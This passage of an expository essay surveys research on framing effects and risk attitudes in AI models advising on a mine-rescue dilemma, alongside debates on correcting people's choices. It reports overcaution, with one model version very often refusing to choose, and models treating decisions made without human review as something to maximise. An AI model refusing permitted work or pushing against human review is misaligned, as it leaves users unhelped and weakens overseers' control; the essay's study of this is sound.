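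However, patients have an authority over their own risks that rescuers lack. In the early 1980s, the manufacturer of the arthritis drug Opren withdrew it after reports of serious and sometimes fatal side effects. Two patients wrote to *The Times* that it gave such relief that people should still be able to take it and accept responsibility for the risk. Whether or not they were right about Opren, the risks they described were to themselves. At the mine, only the miners could accept the risk in that way, so the questions in a decision aid should be about the miners' values.

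Patients who gamble may also gain something the safer option can't give them. Surgery carries a risk now but offers more years later, and the hopeful gamble offers a chance of living past 18 months. If a lottery decides who gets the 40 places in the sure rescue, taking the gamble at the mine is more like choosing a treatment with a 25% chance of a cure over one with a 40% chance of the same cure. Neither fear of immediate death nor hope of a longer life would be a reason to choose the treatment with the lower chance.

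Doctors can also give one patient surgery and the next radiation, depending on what each wants. The rescuers have to choose one plan for all 100 miners, so if the miners in the upper and lower tunnels want different plans, the rescuers can't choose just by asking them about their values.

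## How AI assistants choose and advise

A rescuer could also ask an AI assistant what to do. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the same habits in making choices as the people they advise. Researchers have tested this by asking models to choose between options themselves and to say what someone else should do.

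### Gambles for money

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between pairs of gambles for money. The researchers varied whether the gambles involved gains or losses, which gamble came first, and whether a model had to explain its answer.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained further to work through problems step by step, mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. The researchers compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary chooser who always does this. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) but below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Switching from gains to losses, or reversing the order of the gambles, changed the conversational models' choices a lot but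 had very little effect on the reasoning models.

The conversational models' choices still differed from people's. No leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with the human choices, and the conversational models were considerably more sensitive to gains and losses than the human participants were. Training in mathematics seems to explain most of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Some freely available models come in versions with and without this training, and only the versions with it behaved like reasoning models.

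Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, such as 15 payouts of $100 and 5 of nothing. The conversational models' choices then moved much further from the average payoff, while those of the leading reasoning models moved only a little. This matters for rescues because the person in charge is more likely to have records of earlier attempts than an exact probability such as 25%.

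### People, equipment and forests

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* comes closer to the mine. Its scenarios followed the pattern of the disease problem, with 600 people in an outbreak, pieces of city equipment, hectares of forest or thousands of dollars at risk. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. When given no other information to read, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. DeKay's average for people was about 26 points, so even the least sensitive model was about as sensitive to the wording as people are.

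In other runs, a model could open two, three or four of seven cards before choosing. The cards gave further details, such as each option's cost, timing and worst case. The table shows by how many percentage points loss wording reduced the share of safe choices.

| Model | No cards | Up to two cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
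| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Reading more seems to have helped most of the models, but the cards were slanted against the gamble. Only the benefits card gave an advantage of gambling, while the models nearly always opened the worst-case card. A model that leaned towards the gamble under loss wording therefore read mostly reasons against it, so the gap between its choices under the two wordings could shrink even if it remained just as sensitive to wording. The prompts with cards also had an extra step, which may explain part of the drop in the gap between no cards and two.

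Most of the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, these models chose the safe option there 73% and 66% of the time, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. They may have been repeating a pattern from the many published discussions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, or responding to the mention of deaths. The researchers didn't test which. If the mention of deaths was the cause, the results about money and equipment are a poor guide to what these models would choose in the miners' case.

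Small edits to a problem can also change the result. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* includes a test of Jev, a decision model that gives a probability for each option as well as a choice. In the original version of the problem, the probability Jev gave to the risky option was 34 points higher under loss wording than under gain wording. In an edited version, it was 11 points lower. Jev's choices showed almost none of this, since it still chose the sure option at least 94% of the time under loss wording.

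### How the story changes the choice

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether the kind of situation affects AI models' choices, as well as the wording. Five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning) chose between a safe, a moderate and a risky option, all with the same expected value. Each scenario had one version about gains and one about losses.

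In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was tied. In a border dispute, they chose to match the other side's moves instead of negotiating 75% of the time when facing a loss and 32% when facing a gain. The pattern reversed in a story about changing careers, where they chose the safe option 87% of the time when facing a loss and 42% when facing a gain. In a business merger, whether they faced a loss or a gain made little difference. When Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics, without the stories, the pattern disappeared.

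These results are weaker evidence of inconsistency than the disease problem, because Payne's two versions often describe different situations. A coach whose team is 15 points behind with two minutes left has a better reason to take risks than one whose team is tied. Payne does show that a model can make opposite choices with the same numbers, depending on the story around them. Payne also found little connection between how often a model calculated the expected values and how strongly the story affected it.

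### Advice to someone else

When people ask an assistant about a risky choice, the choice is usually their own. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which a user asks what to do about a treatment, an investment, a career move or a legal dispute. In one scenario, a user considering a treatment for a chronic condition mentions a 60% chance that it will lead to a good result. In the loss version, the same user mentions a 40% chance that it won't. Each model answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

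The two wordings led to different answers in 32.4% of cases. In 98% of these changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain"; direct reversals between "yes" and "no" occurred in only 0.6% of all cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two patterns made up 92% of the changes, so when the answer changed, loss wording nearly always made the advice more discouraging. Loss wording also raised the models' ratings of how risky the plan was, especially when the chance of success was only 20%.

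| Model | Cases in which wording changed the advice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is notable here because it was one of the reasoning models that wording hardly affected in the experiments with money, probably because those gambles gave it everything it needed for a calculation. The advice scenarios gave one probability and no measure of how good or bad the outcomes would be, so the model couldn't calculate an answer and had to use judgement. For the same reason, "uncertain" may often have been the most sensible reply.

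Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on three of the models. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing reduced the changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Rewriting the user's message reduced them to 6.7%. Whichever wording the user had chosen, the model read the same sentence, which gave a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 40% chance of not getting one.

That is about as low as the figure could go, because these models gave different answers 7.1% of the time even when the researchers repeated exactly the same question. The result also follows almost automatically from the method, which turns both wordings into the same sentence and so leaves the model no difference to respond to. The remedy is a good one for a company building an assistant, but it doesn't show that the models reason any better about probabilities or that the advice they settle on is right. When patients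 saw both survival and death rates, their choices didn't always fall halfway between those made under each wording alone, and a standard sentence that puts the good outcome first could bias a model in a similar way.

### Newer models

The models discussed so far are all older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. The most recent large test, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its basic question offered a choice between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that maximises expected value, and takes the sure amount in a tie, should switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens.

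OpenAI's full-sized models have moved steadily towards that point. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. They have also become much steadier. Across dozens of rewordings of the question, the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved, while those of Opus 5 varied noticeably. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable, but a higher score on its measures means more variation.)

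Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends come from models calculating the average. A model that does this will look risk-neutral, and it will also look consistent because it gets the same answer however someone puts the question. This would explain why the older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the sure amounts together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

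Some of the newer models also choose differently depending on who bears the risk. Five of the nine were more cautious with a human's tokens than with their own. Opus 5 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at about 8 tokens for a person and 9.1 for itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. Eight tokens are 40% of the prize, so Opus 5 treated a sure 40% as about equal to an even chance of the whole prize. If it treated miners' lives the same way, it would give up 40 certain survivors only if the chance of saving everyone was at least about 50%, although the break-even chance is 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol would gamble at anything above 40%, so neither model would take the 25% gamble.

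An adviser built on one of these models therefore probably wouldn't share the rescuer's attraction to the gamble, but it might have the opposite problem. In realistic scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually calculated an average and stopped there. When the scenario offered an AI system more decisions without human review, these models treated the number of such decisions as something to maximise. Their arithmetic was correct, but it didn't show whether the number was worth maximising. Someone who wants the miners to share one fate would object to a calculation that counts only survivors for the same reason.

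Opus 5 behaved differently in about half of these scenarios. In one, it managed a pension fund for teachers and could take a sure return of 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. It calculated that the gamble had the higher average return but chose the sure one, explaining that this was partly because the teachers hadn't consented to the risk and would bear its consequences. Models' explanations don't always match what produced their answers, so this may not be the real cause. But it is a good reason, and it also applies to the miners.

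Mikaelson and colleagues report that a later version, Opus 5.5, very often refused to choose, and they worry that the newest models are heading towards either refusal or rigid calculation. Their test used only even chances, so it can't show how a model treats a 25% chance, and it did little to compare gain wording with loss wording. It also included no choice like the one in the mine, so nobody has shown whether the latest models give extra weight to an outcome with no deaths. The models did behave differently when large sums of money were at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about a $10 gamble but would give up around 8% of the average payoff to avoid a gamble worth $10 million.

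### A narrow range of attitudes

A rescuer who asks ten AI models about the gamble may hear less variety than the range of views ten human colleagues would probably give. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 people with six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks that involved steering a drone, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and investing money.

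At each step, the person or model first rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose what to do. The rating showed whether a chooser had missed a danger or had noticed it and gone ahead. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. As a group, the models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did.

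Six models are too few to tell us much about AI in general, and these six agree perfectly only if one is excluded. The narrow range still matters if many people consult the same few assistants, because a cautious model could then push far more decisions the same way than a cautious doctor could.

Models may also misjudge how cautious their users are. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and o1-mini could predict people's choices between lotteries from their age, sex, education, income and city. The participants lived in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and the models predicted more caution than they had shown. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate when the prompts were in Chinese, even though that was closer to the language the participants normally used. Both models are old now, and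 the stakes were money. An assistant that made the same assumption in the mine case would underestimate how many people prefer the gamble.

### How far people follow the advice

What AI models recommend matters mainly if people follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how their choices performed. The employees then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their plans. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a more cautious one from GPT-4o, although both models had used the same table of information.

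About 81% of participants changed their plan, and nearly all of them moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% as large as the gap between the two recommendations. Those who saw the aggressive advice took more risk and had higher expected returns, but not detectably better returns for the risk they took. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

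A pension saver can move halfway towards a recommendation, but rescuers have to choose one plan or the other, so advice would change nothing for some of them and reverse the decision for others. The Korean result also suggests that the outcome could depend on which assistant a rescuer uses, since two models from the same company gave quite different advice about risk.

Assistants seem less effective at correcting a belief that someone already holds. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes work by the MIT economist Eric So with Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross. They built a chatbot to challenge common misconceptions about money, and people who talked to it moved away from those beliefs, a change that lasted. An ordinary chatbot had only about as much effect as asking people to reconsider their belief or giving them a box in which to explain it. Eric So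 attributes this limited effect partly to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with and flatter their users.

Findings about financial misconceptions don't by themselves show that a rescue service should use a chatbot designed to argue against the gamble. Financial misconceptions, such as a false idea about how interest works, are beliefs that someone can check. A rescuer's misjudgement of the odds can also be checked, but their unwillingness to leave 60 people behind is not a factual error. A chatbot that is good at changing minds might change that unwillingness too.

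In other research, So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang found that people thought human financial advisers were more competent than AI ones, but were more reluctant to tell them about embarrassing mistakes such as frivolous spending. An adviser would need to know if a rescuer was mostly afraid of being blamed for the 60 deaths, and the rescuer might find that easier to admit to an AI.

### What people want from an AI adviser

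Kassirer and colleagues found that people facing a hard medical choice prefer a doctor who recommends an option. They may not want this from AI. *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, a blog post, summarises Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov's study of health and financial advice. Participants wanted a human expert to set out the options and recommend one, but wanted an AI system to leave the choice to them after setting out the options.

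That preference could change as people get used to AI, or as companies make it seem more human. Wiesenfeld and Nov cite research in which people were much more willing to follow advice from a person than from an AI system, but the difference nearly vanished when the system had human-like features. They also point out that many people who say they want to stay in control use AI agents that make decisions for them. The Korean savers, who hadn't asked for a recommendation, mostly moved towards the one they received.

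People will also listen to an adviser who disagrees with them if the adviser argues from what they care about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. Each person saw replies from three AI advisers. The first recommended what the person's values seemed to favour, for reasons that fitted those values. The second made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite.

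When choosing whom to ask for advice, people picked that last adviser most often, 40% of the time. They may have wanted to hear the best case against their own inclination from an adviser who understood it. However, the researchers inferred each person's inclination from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" decision. The preference for this adviser weakened when people imagined giving the advisers new tasks. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting an adviser act on their behalf.

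In the mine case, an adviser could likewise start from the rescuer's values. If the rescuer wants to gamble so that every miner has a chance, the adviser could suggest the lottery for the 40 places.

An assistant can argue this way only if it knows the person's reasons. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a design that asks for those reasons first. Twenty-one people used two assistants based on GPT-4o to choose investments for an imaginary cautious client. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked users to write down their plan and their reasons, then added comments at the relevant points in their text.

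The second design fitted better with how people were already thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, though with so few participants that difference could easily be due to chance. The first took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants split evenly over which they preferred. The commenting design would suit the rescuer well, because an assistant can respond precisely to a written reason such as "at least this way they all have a chance". It would suit them less if rising water left only five minutes to decide.

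### The companies' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should treat users. Anthropic set out its rules in a constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which it revised several times during 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI ask for much the same thing on honesty and flattery. Anthropic wants Claude to give its real assessment even when the user won't like it, to volunteer information the user would want, and never to manipulate anyone. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put bad news kindly, as long as it doesn't create a false impression. OpenAI tells its models that they exist to help users, not to flatter them, and that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question. That rule would forbid a model from giving the rescuer different odds for different wordings of the same question. It is less clear whether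 the rule covers a recommendation that shifts from "uncertain" to "no", which is what Zhang and colleagues mostly found.

Anthropic also asks Claude to point out when a plan seems mistaken, but to respect the final decision of the person it is working for. OpenAI similarly asks its models to speak up briefly if a user's plan seems to conflict with the user's own longer-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern.

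How far this deference goes depends on who could be hurt. Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should usually lean towards their freedom to choose. When other people are at risk, Anthropic wants Claude to consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented.

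Suppose the rescuer in charge at the mine explains both plans to an assistant, writes that nobody is getting left behind, and asks for help drafting the order for the 25% attempt. Under either company's rules, the assistant should first make sure the rescuer knows how likely the attempt is to fail and how many lives would be lost on average, rather than praise the rescuer's courage and start drafting. If the assistant thinks the attempt is a mistake, it should say so and explain why, and it could mention the lottery.

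Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant's grounds for objecting then depend on the rescuer's goals. If the rescuer wants as many miners as possible to live, the order conflicts with that aim, and the assistant has a clear reason to object. If the rescuer wants all the miners to share one fate, the order fits that goal, and any objection has to be about the people it endangers. The assistant can't tell from one message which goal the rescuer has, so it should ask.

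Anthropic's factors raise a different difficulty, which is that the rescuer, unlike a patient choosing an operation, would be risking other people's lives. The harm would be irreversible, and nobody has asked the miners. Claude therefore has reason to press the rescuer harder than it would press a patient, and to suggest contacting the miners if a telephone line is working. These factors aren't obviously a reason to refuse, because the rescuer can give the order without any help, and refusing might end the conversation while the rescuer could still change their mind.

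The rules are therefore fairly clear about the assistant's first reply. They give much less guidance on what it should say next if the rescuer answers that they understand the figures and still want the order, and that the miners can't be reached.

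## Whether an adviser should correct, argue or defer

An assistant that gets this answer can help draft the order or keep arguing. It could also bypass the rescuer, treating the rescuer's answers as data, correcting them for known biases and returning whichever plan then ranks highest. Economists have developed a serious version of this approach for people who can't be asked again, though it sounds high-handed.

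### Correcting a choice by calculation

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have little to guide the decision except a survey in which the patient chose between hypothetical treatments. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a way to use such answers even when they conflict.

Researchers can measure a person's utilities by asking which sure outcome would be as good as a given gamble, or what chance of success would make a gamble as good as a given sure outcome. Under expected utility theory, both questions should lead to the same utilities, but in practice they often don't. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008) warn that advice based on such biased utilities may not be in the person's best interests.

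The correction has three steps:

1. Find the version of prospect theory that best fits the person's choices. This gives a value curve, a number for loss aversion and a set of probability weights.
2. Drop the loss aversion, and replace the weights with the real probabilities.
3. Keep the value curve, and pick the option with the highest expected utility according to that curve.

The method treats the curve as a record of what the person wants and everything else as distortion. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the method removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question.

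Suppose a disease threatens 600 people, and a person must choose between a sure rescue that leaves 400 of them dead and a gamble with a 20% chance of saving everyone and an 80% chance of losing everyone. If the person's choices fit the formulas from the money experiments exactly, they see 400 deaths as 0.70 times as bad as 600 and treat the 80% chance as if it were 67%. The sure rescue then scores 0.70 for badness and the gamble 0.67, so the person gambles. (As before, loss aversion cancels out.) After the correction, the 80% chance counts as 80%, which raises the gamble's score to 0.80, and the person chooses the sure rescue.

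At a 31% chance of success, the corrected scores are 0.69 for the gamble and 0.70 for the sure rescue. Lower scores are better, so the gamble still ranks first, although it saves 14 fewer people on average.

| Chance of saving all 600 | Average number the gamble saves | Better by expected lives | Person's own choice | Corrected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90 | Sure rescue | Sure rescue | Sure rescue |
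| 20% | 120 | Sure rescue | Gamble | Sure rescue |
| 31% | 186 | Sure rescue | Gamble | Gamble |
| 35% | 210 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

In the mine, under the corrected curve, the gamble is better only if its chance of success is above 36%, so the correction would overturn the rescuer's order.

The correction leaves psychic numbing in place. It assumes that each further death really matters less to this person, when many people would say that all deaths count equally and that their fading reaction is the mistake. It also leaves some of the framing effect. With the loss wording used above, the corrected calculation favours the gamble above a 30% chance, but if the same person had read about lives saved, the threshold would be 38%. At the break-even chance of 33%, the corrected advice would therefore be to gamble if the problem said "die" and not to gamble if it said "saved".

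Correcting a patient's answer can change the treatment. Suppose a patient facing the lung cancer figures given earlier said that living two years for certain would be as good as an even chance of living ten years or dying immediately. At face value, that answer narrowly favours radiation. But people in the money experiments treated an even chance of a gain as though it were about 42%. If this patient did the same, the utility of two years falls from 0.50 to 0.42, which narrowly favours surgery. The doctor would then be operating because of an adjustment that the patient never saw, based on how a group of students chose between sums of money.

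### What the fitted curve measures

Economists who dislike paternalism often make an exception for means paternalism, which overrides people's judgement about how to reach their goals but leaves the goals alone. To justify correction by calculation on these grounds, an adviser has to know the person's goals and a better way of reaching them. Thoma (2023) argues in *Merely Means Paternalist?* that the method usually meets neither condition, even if expected utility is the right standard and prospect theory describes people accurately.

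The curve records only how the person ranks outcomes, but people may also care about the gamble itself. Two rescuers could make the same choices for different reasons. One cares only about the number of deaths and plays down the chance of failure. The other understands the odds and wants every miner to have some chance. Their choices produce the same fitted curve, so the calculation corrects both in the same way, which helps the first rescuer but overrides the second one's goal.

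Defenders of the method can answer that we should describe the outcomes more fully, so that "sixty miners died" and "sixty miners died without having had a chance" could have different utilities. Thoma replies that this works only if we already know what the person cares about, and we can't learn that from their choices alone. We might learn it by talking to them, but the method is meant for cases where that is impossible.

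Loss aversion raises a similar problem. Bleichrodt and colleagues want to remove it only when it comes from irrelevant changes in description. If someone has a real reason to mind a loss more than an equal gain, Bleichrodt and colleagues would count that as part of the person's utility. Thoma doubts that anyone could separate the two kinds of loss aversion in practice.

The shape of the curve is also open to doubt, because a dislike of taking chances can bend it too. Thoma does find some evidence for the method. In at least two studies, curves fitted with prospect theory matched people's direct judgements of how much they preferred one outcome to another when no risk was involved. But one of them used only simple gambles with money to gain.

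When the person is available, an adviser can check this by asking how bad 400 deaths would be compared with 200. If the money curve measures how much they value lives, they should say about 1.84 times as bad. If they are sure it's twice as bad, the curve doesn't measure that, and an adviser shouldn't use it to recommend the gamble at 31%.

### Whether reason requires risk neutrality

Even a perfect measure of what people value wouldn't determine how much risk they should take to get it. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally however many he has already eaten. Offered 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 100, he takes the 47. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies the same way but takes the gamble. Thoma thinks neither is making a mistake.

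An adviser who corrected the Cookie Monster by calculation would push him towards his cousin's choice. This would treat all of his caution as an error, as if he had been trying to maximise the average number of cookies. Thoma compares this with making someone take the right-hand road when the left-hand road leads to the same place equally well. The axioms of expected utility don't require this correction either, because a cautious Cookie Monster can satisfy all of them.

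If an adviser has to make someone's choices consistent, Thoma would rather look for the expected utility model that stays closest to what the person already chooses. If we know only the point at which the person in the disease problem switches plans, an expected utility model can match it exactly by using a flatter curve (an exponent of about 0.45). This preserves their choice to gamble at 20%, which the other method would change. With many choices to fit, the model would have to compromise between them, but it would change as few as possible.

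That is a good argument against overriding a choice that affects only the person making it, but it is much weaker when the choice affects other people. Thoma is discussing policies meant to benefit the person whose choice they override. Under the closest-fitting model, a rescuer could keep a preference that loses 15 lives on average merely because it can be made consistent.

### Whether there is a hidden preference to recover

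Other critics doubt that there are true preferences for correction to uncover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that methods like this one model a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the shell should reveal the agent's true preferences. They see no reason to think that such an agent exists.

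They imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then give Joe unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may not know which is better overall. If he doesn't, he can still pick whichever is at the front without making an error in reasoning.

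They also ask what error the probability weights are supposed to represent. People who make Allais's choices have just read that an outcome has a 1% chance, and they would say 1% if asked how likely it was. They behave as if they believed something false, but that doesn't mean they believe it.

An adviser at the mine can check whether the rescuer misjudges the odds by asking how likely the attempt is to fail. A rescuer who correctly answers "three times out of four" doesn't hold a false belief about the odds, whatever weight a fitted model gives them.

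One defence of correction accepts that there is no inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality and bases corrected preferences on the structural kind. On this view, someone's preferences only have to fit together, so we don't have to imagine a flawless reasoner who produced them. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about psychology, but it leaves open which consistent set of preferences to choose.

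Bleichrodt and colleagues were more modest about their method than some of this debate suggests. They admitted, in a passage Infante and colleagues quote, that several assumptions are "controversial, such as the very existence of true underlying preferences", and they offered the correction as the best they could do when somebody has to decide using poor data. Infante and colleagues don't object to that, provided nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

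The fitting may also go wrong. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, found that a majority of their student participants responded to the net payment rather than the loss frame. A correction that assumes such people were reacting to losses would address a problem they don't have.

### Public values and expert corrections

Governments face the same question on a larger scale. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's view of environmental dangers with its own experts' view. Radioactive waste and nuclear accidents were among the public's top concerns, but the experts left both out of their ranking. The experts ranked radon gas in homes highly, while the public put it near the bottom.

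In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) reviews Slovic's defence of the public. Slovic argues that experts mostly count expected deaths, while ordinary people also ask whether a danger is involuntary, unfairly distributed, potentially catastrophic or a threat to future generations. He considers these concerns legitimate and argues that the public has a "rival rationality", and that experts and the public should respect each other's way of thinking.

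Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks much of the disagreement comes from people getting the facts wrong. Slovic's own studies show that people overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes. Sunstein also points out that the researchers gave people a list of concerns and asked them to rate each danger against it, so the ratings may describe people's fears without explaining them. Smoking ranked 9th out of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, and it's hard to see how fairness or consent could account for that gap.

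People may also see a danger without seeing the drawbacks of removing it. Sunstein borrows Howard Margolis's example of New York parents who demanded that asbestos be removed from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. The parents changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks.

Experts have biases too. For example, toxicologists who work for industry are more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. But Sunstein concludes that policy should generally follow the evidence, while taking account of any values the public still holds after reflection.

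With that concession, the two sides are closer. Both would correct a rescuer who had misheard the odds, and both would listen to one who knew the odds and could explain what else mattered. Slovic's list also doesn't clearly support the gamble. If it is already settled which 40 people would survive, the sure rescue distributes the danger very unequally, which counts against it. But the gamble has a 75% chance that everyone dies, and potential for catastrophe is also on the list. Nor does Slovic defend every gut reaction, since his work on psychic numbing shows that feelings can be a very poor guide to how many people die.

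### An assistant as a proxy or a tool

When an AI system acts for someone, its designers have to decide in advance whose attitude to risk it will follow. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities report funded by OpenAI, describes two approaches. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might when booking a restaurant. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developers set or tightly limit its attitude to risk, and users choose among tools by their track records.

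The tool model resembles the way many people save for retirement. An investment company offers a cautious, a moderate and an aggressive portfolio, shows how much each would have earned and lost in the past, and doesn't offer one made up entirely of shares. A rescue service could likewise choose its software by comparing how many people each version is expected to save and how often it would lose everyone.

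Which model is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser secretly makes a wild bet with the saver's pension and wins, leaving the saver slightly richer. A saver who was cautious only to protect the money has lost nothing and could be happy with a tool, but one who also cared about not taking such chances has lost something and needs a proxy.

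As a compromise, developers can build a proxy with guardrails, which follows its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. Similarly, a driver who likes speed wouldn't be entitled to a self-driving car that weaves through traffic. Human professionals can also decline some requests. Doctors don't have to order every test an anxious patient wants, and a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting everything into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help.

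In the mine case, a pure proxy would copy the rescuer's willingness to gamble, even though the miners are the ones in danger. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) calls uncertainty about whom an artificial agent acts for the "moral proxy problem". The agent could act for its individual user, or for the designers and regulators responsible for every copy of it.

How much risk looks reasonable depends on whether the choice is made once or many times. Suppose the gamble had a 45% chance of saving all 100 miners. A single rescuer might fairly prefer to save 40 for certain, because the gamble would probably save no one. But if a company's assistant advised on 1,000 separate floods, always gambling would save about 45,000 people instead of 40,000, and would almost certainly do better overall. If the chance were only 25% and the assistant went along with rescuers who wanted to gamble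 every time, about 15,000 more people would die than if the rescuers had always taken the certain option.

Taking the wider view can also change which options are available. Thoma's London School of Economics post *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Someone programming one car has to take the other cars' behaviour as given, while someone programming all of them can look for the combination of driving styles that is safest.

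The wider view favours risk neutrality, and Thoma thinks designers have adopted it too readily. People tend to have different attitudes to small and large risks, which is inconsistent under expected utility theory. But the theory doesn't determine which of the two attitudes they should change, according to the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A company that wants its assistant to be as cautious as its users would therefore have to decide which of their attitudes to copy.

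### Learning a person's attitude to risk

A proxy also has to learn its user's attitude. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of doing this. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between lotteries for money, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 similar choices themselves, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict from either the earlier choices or the written instructions.

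| What the model had to go on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that the model wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two of a person's earlier choices predicted their decisions as well as their written instructions did, as long as those choices weren't easy ones. People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. They wrote short instructions that used words such as "highest" and "chance", while the model's instructions were over six times as long and referred more to expected value. People who made more Allais-type choices were harder to predict by either method, and accuracy fell more for predictions based on their instructions than for those based on their choices.

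Participants also had to choose which source the agent should use. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the better source, which isn't reliably better than guessing.

Learning from people's choices gives a small advantage in predicting them, but predicting people isn't the same as advising them well. An agent that learns from someone's choices will learn their mistakes along with their values, and its advice will reflect both. In the mine case, the agent would need the rescuer's earlier choices about lives, and few rescuers have made any. If those choices came from training exercises that described outcomes as deaths, the agent might learn a preference for gambling that the rescuer would not have shown if the exercises had described outcomes as survivors.

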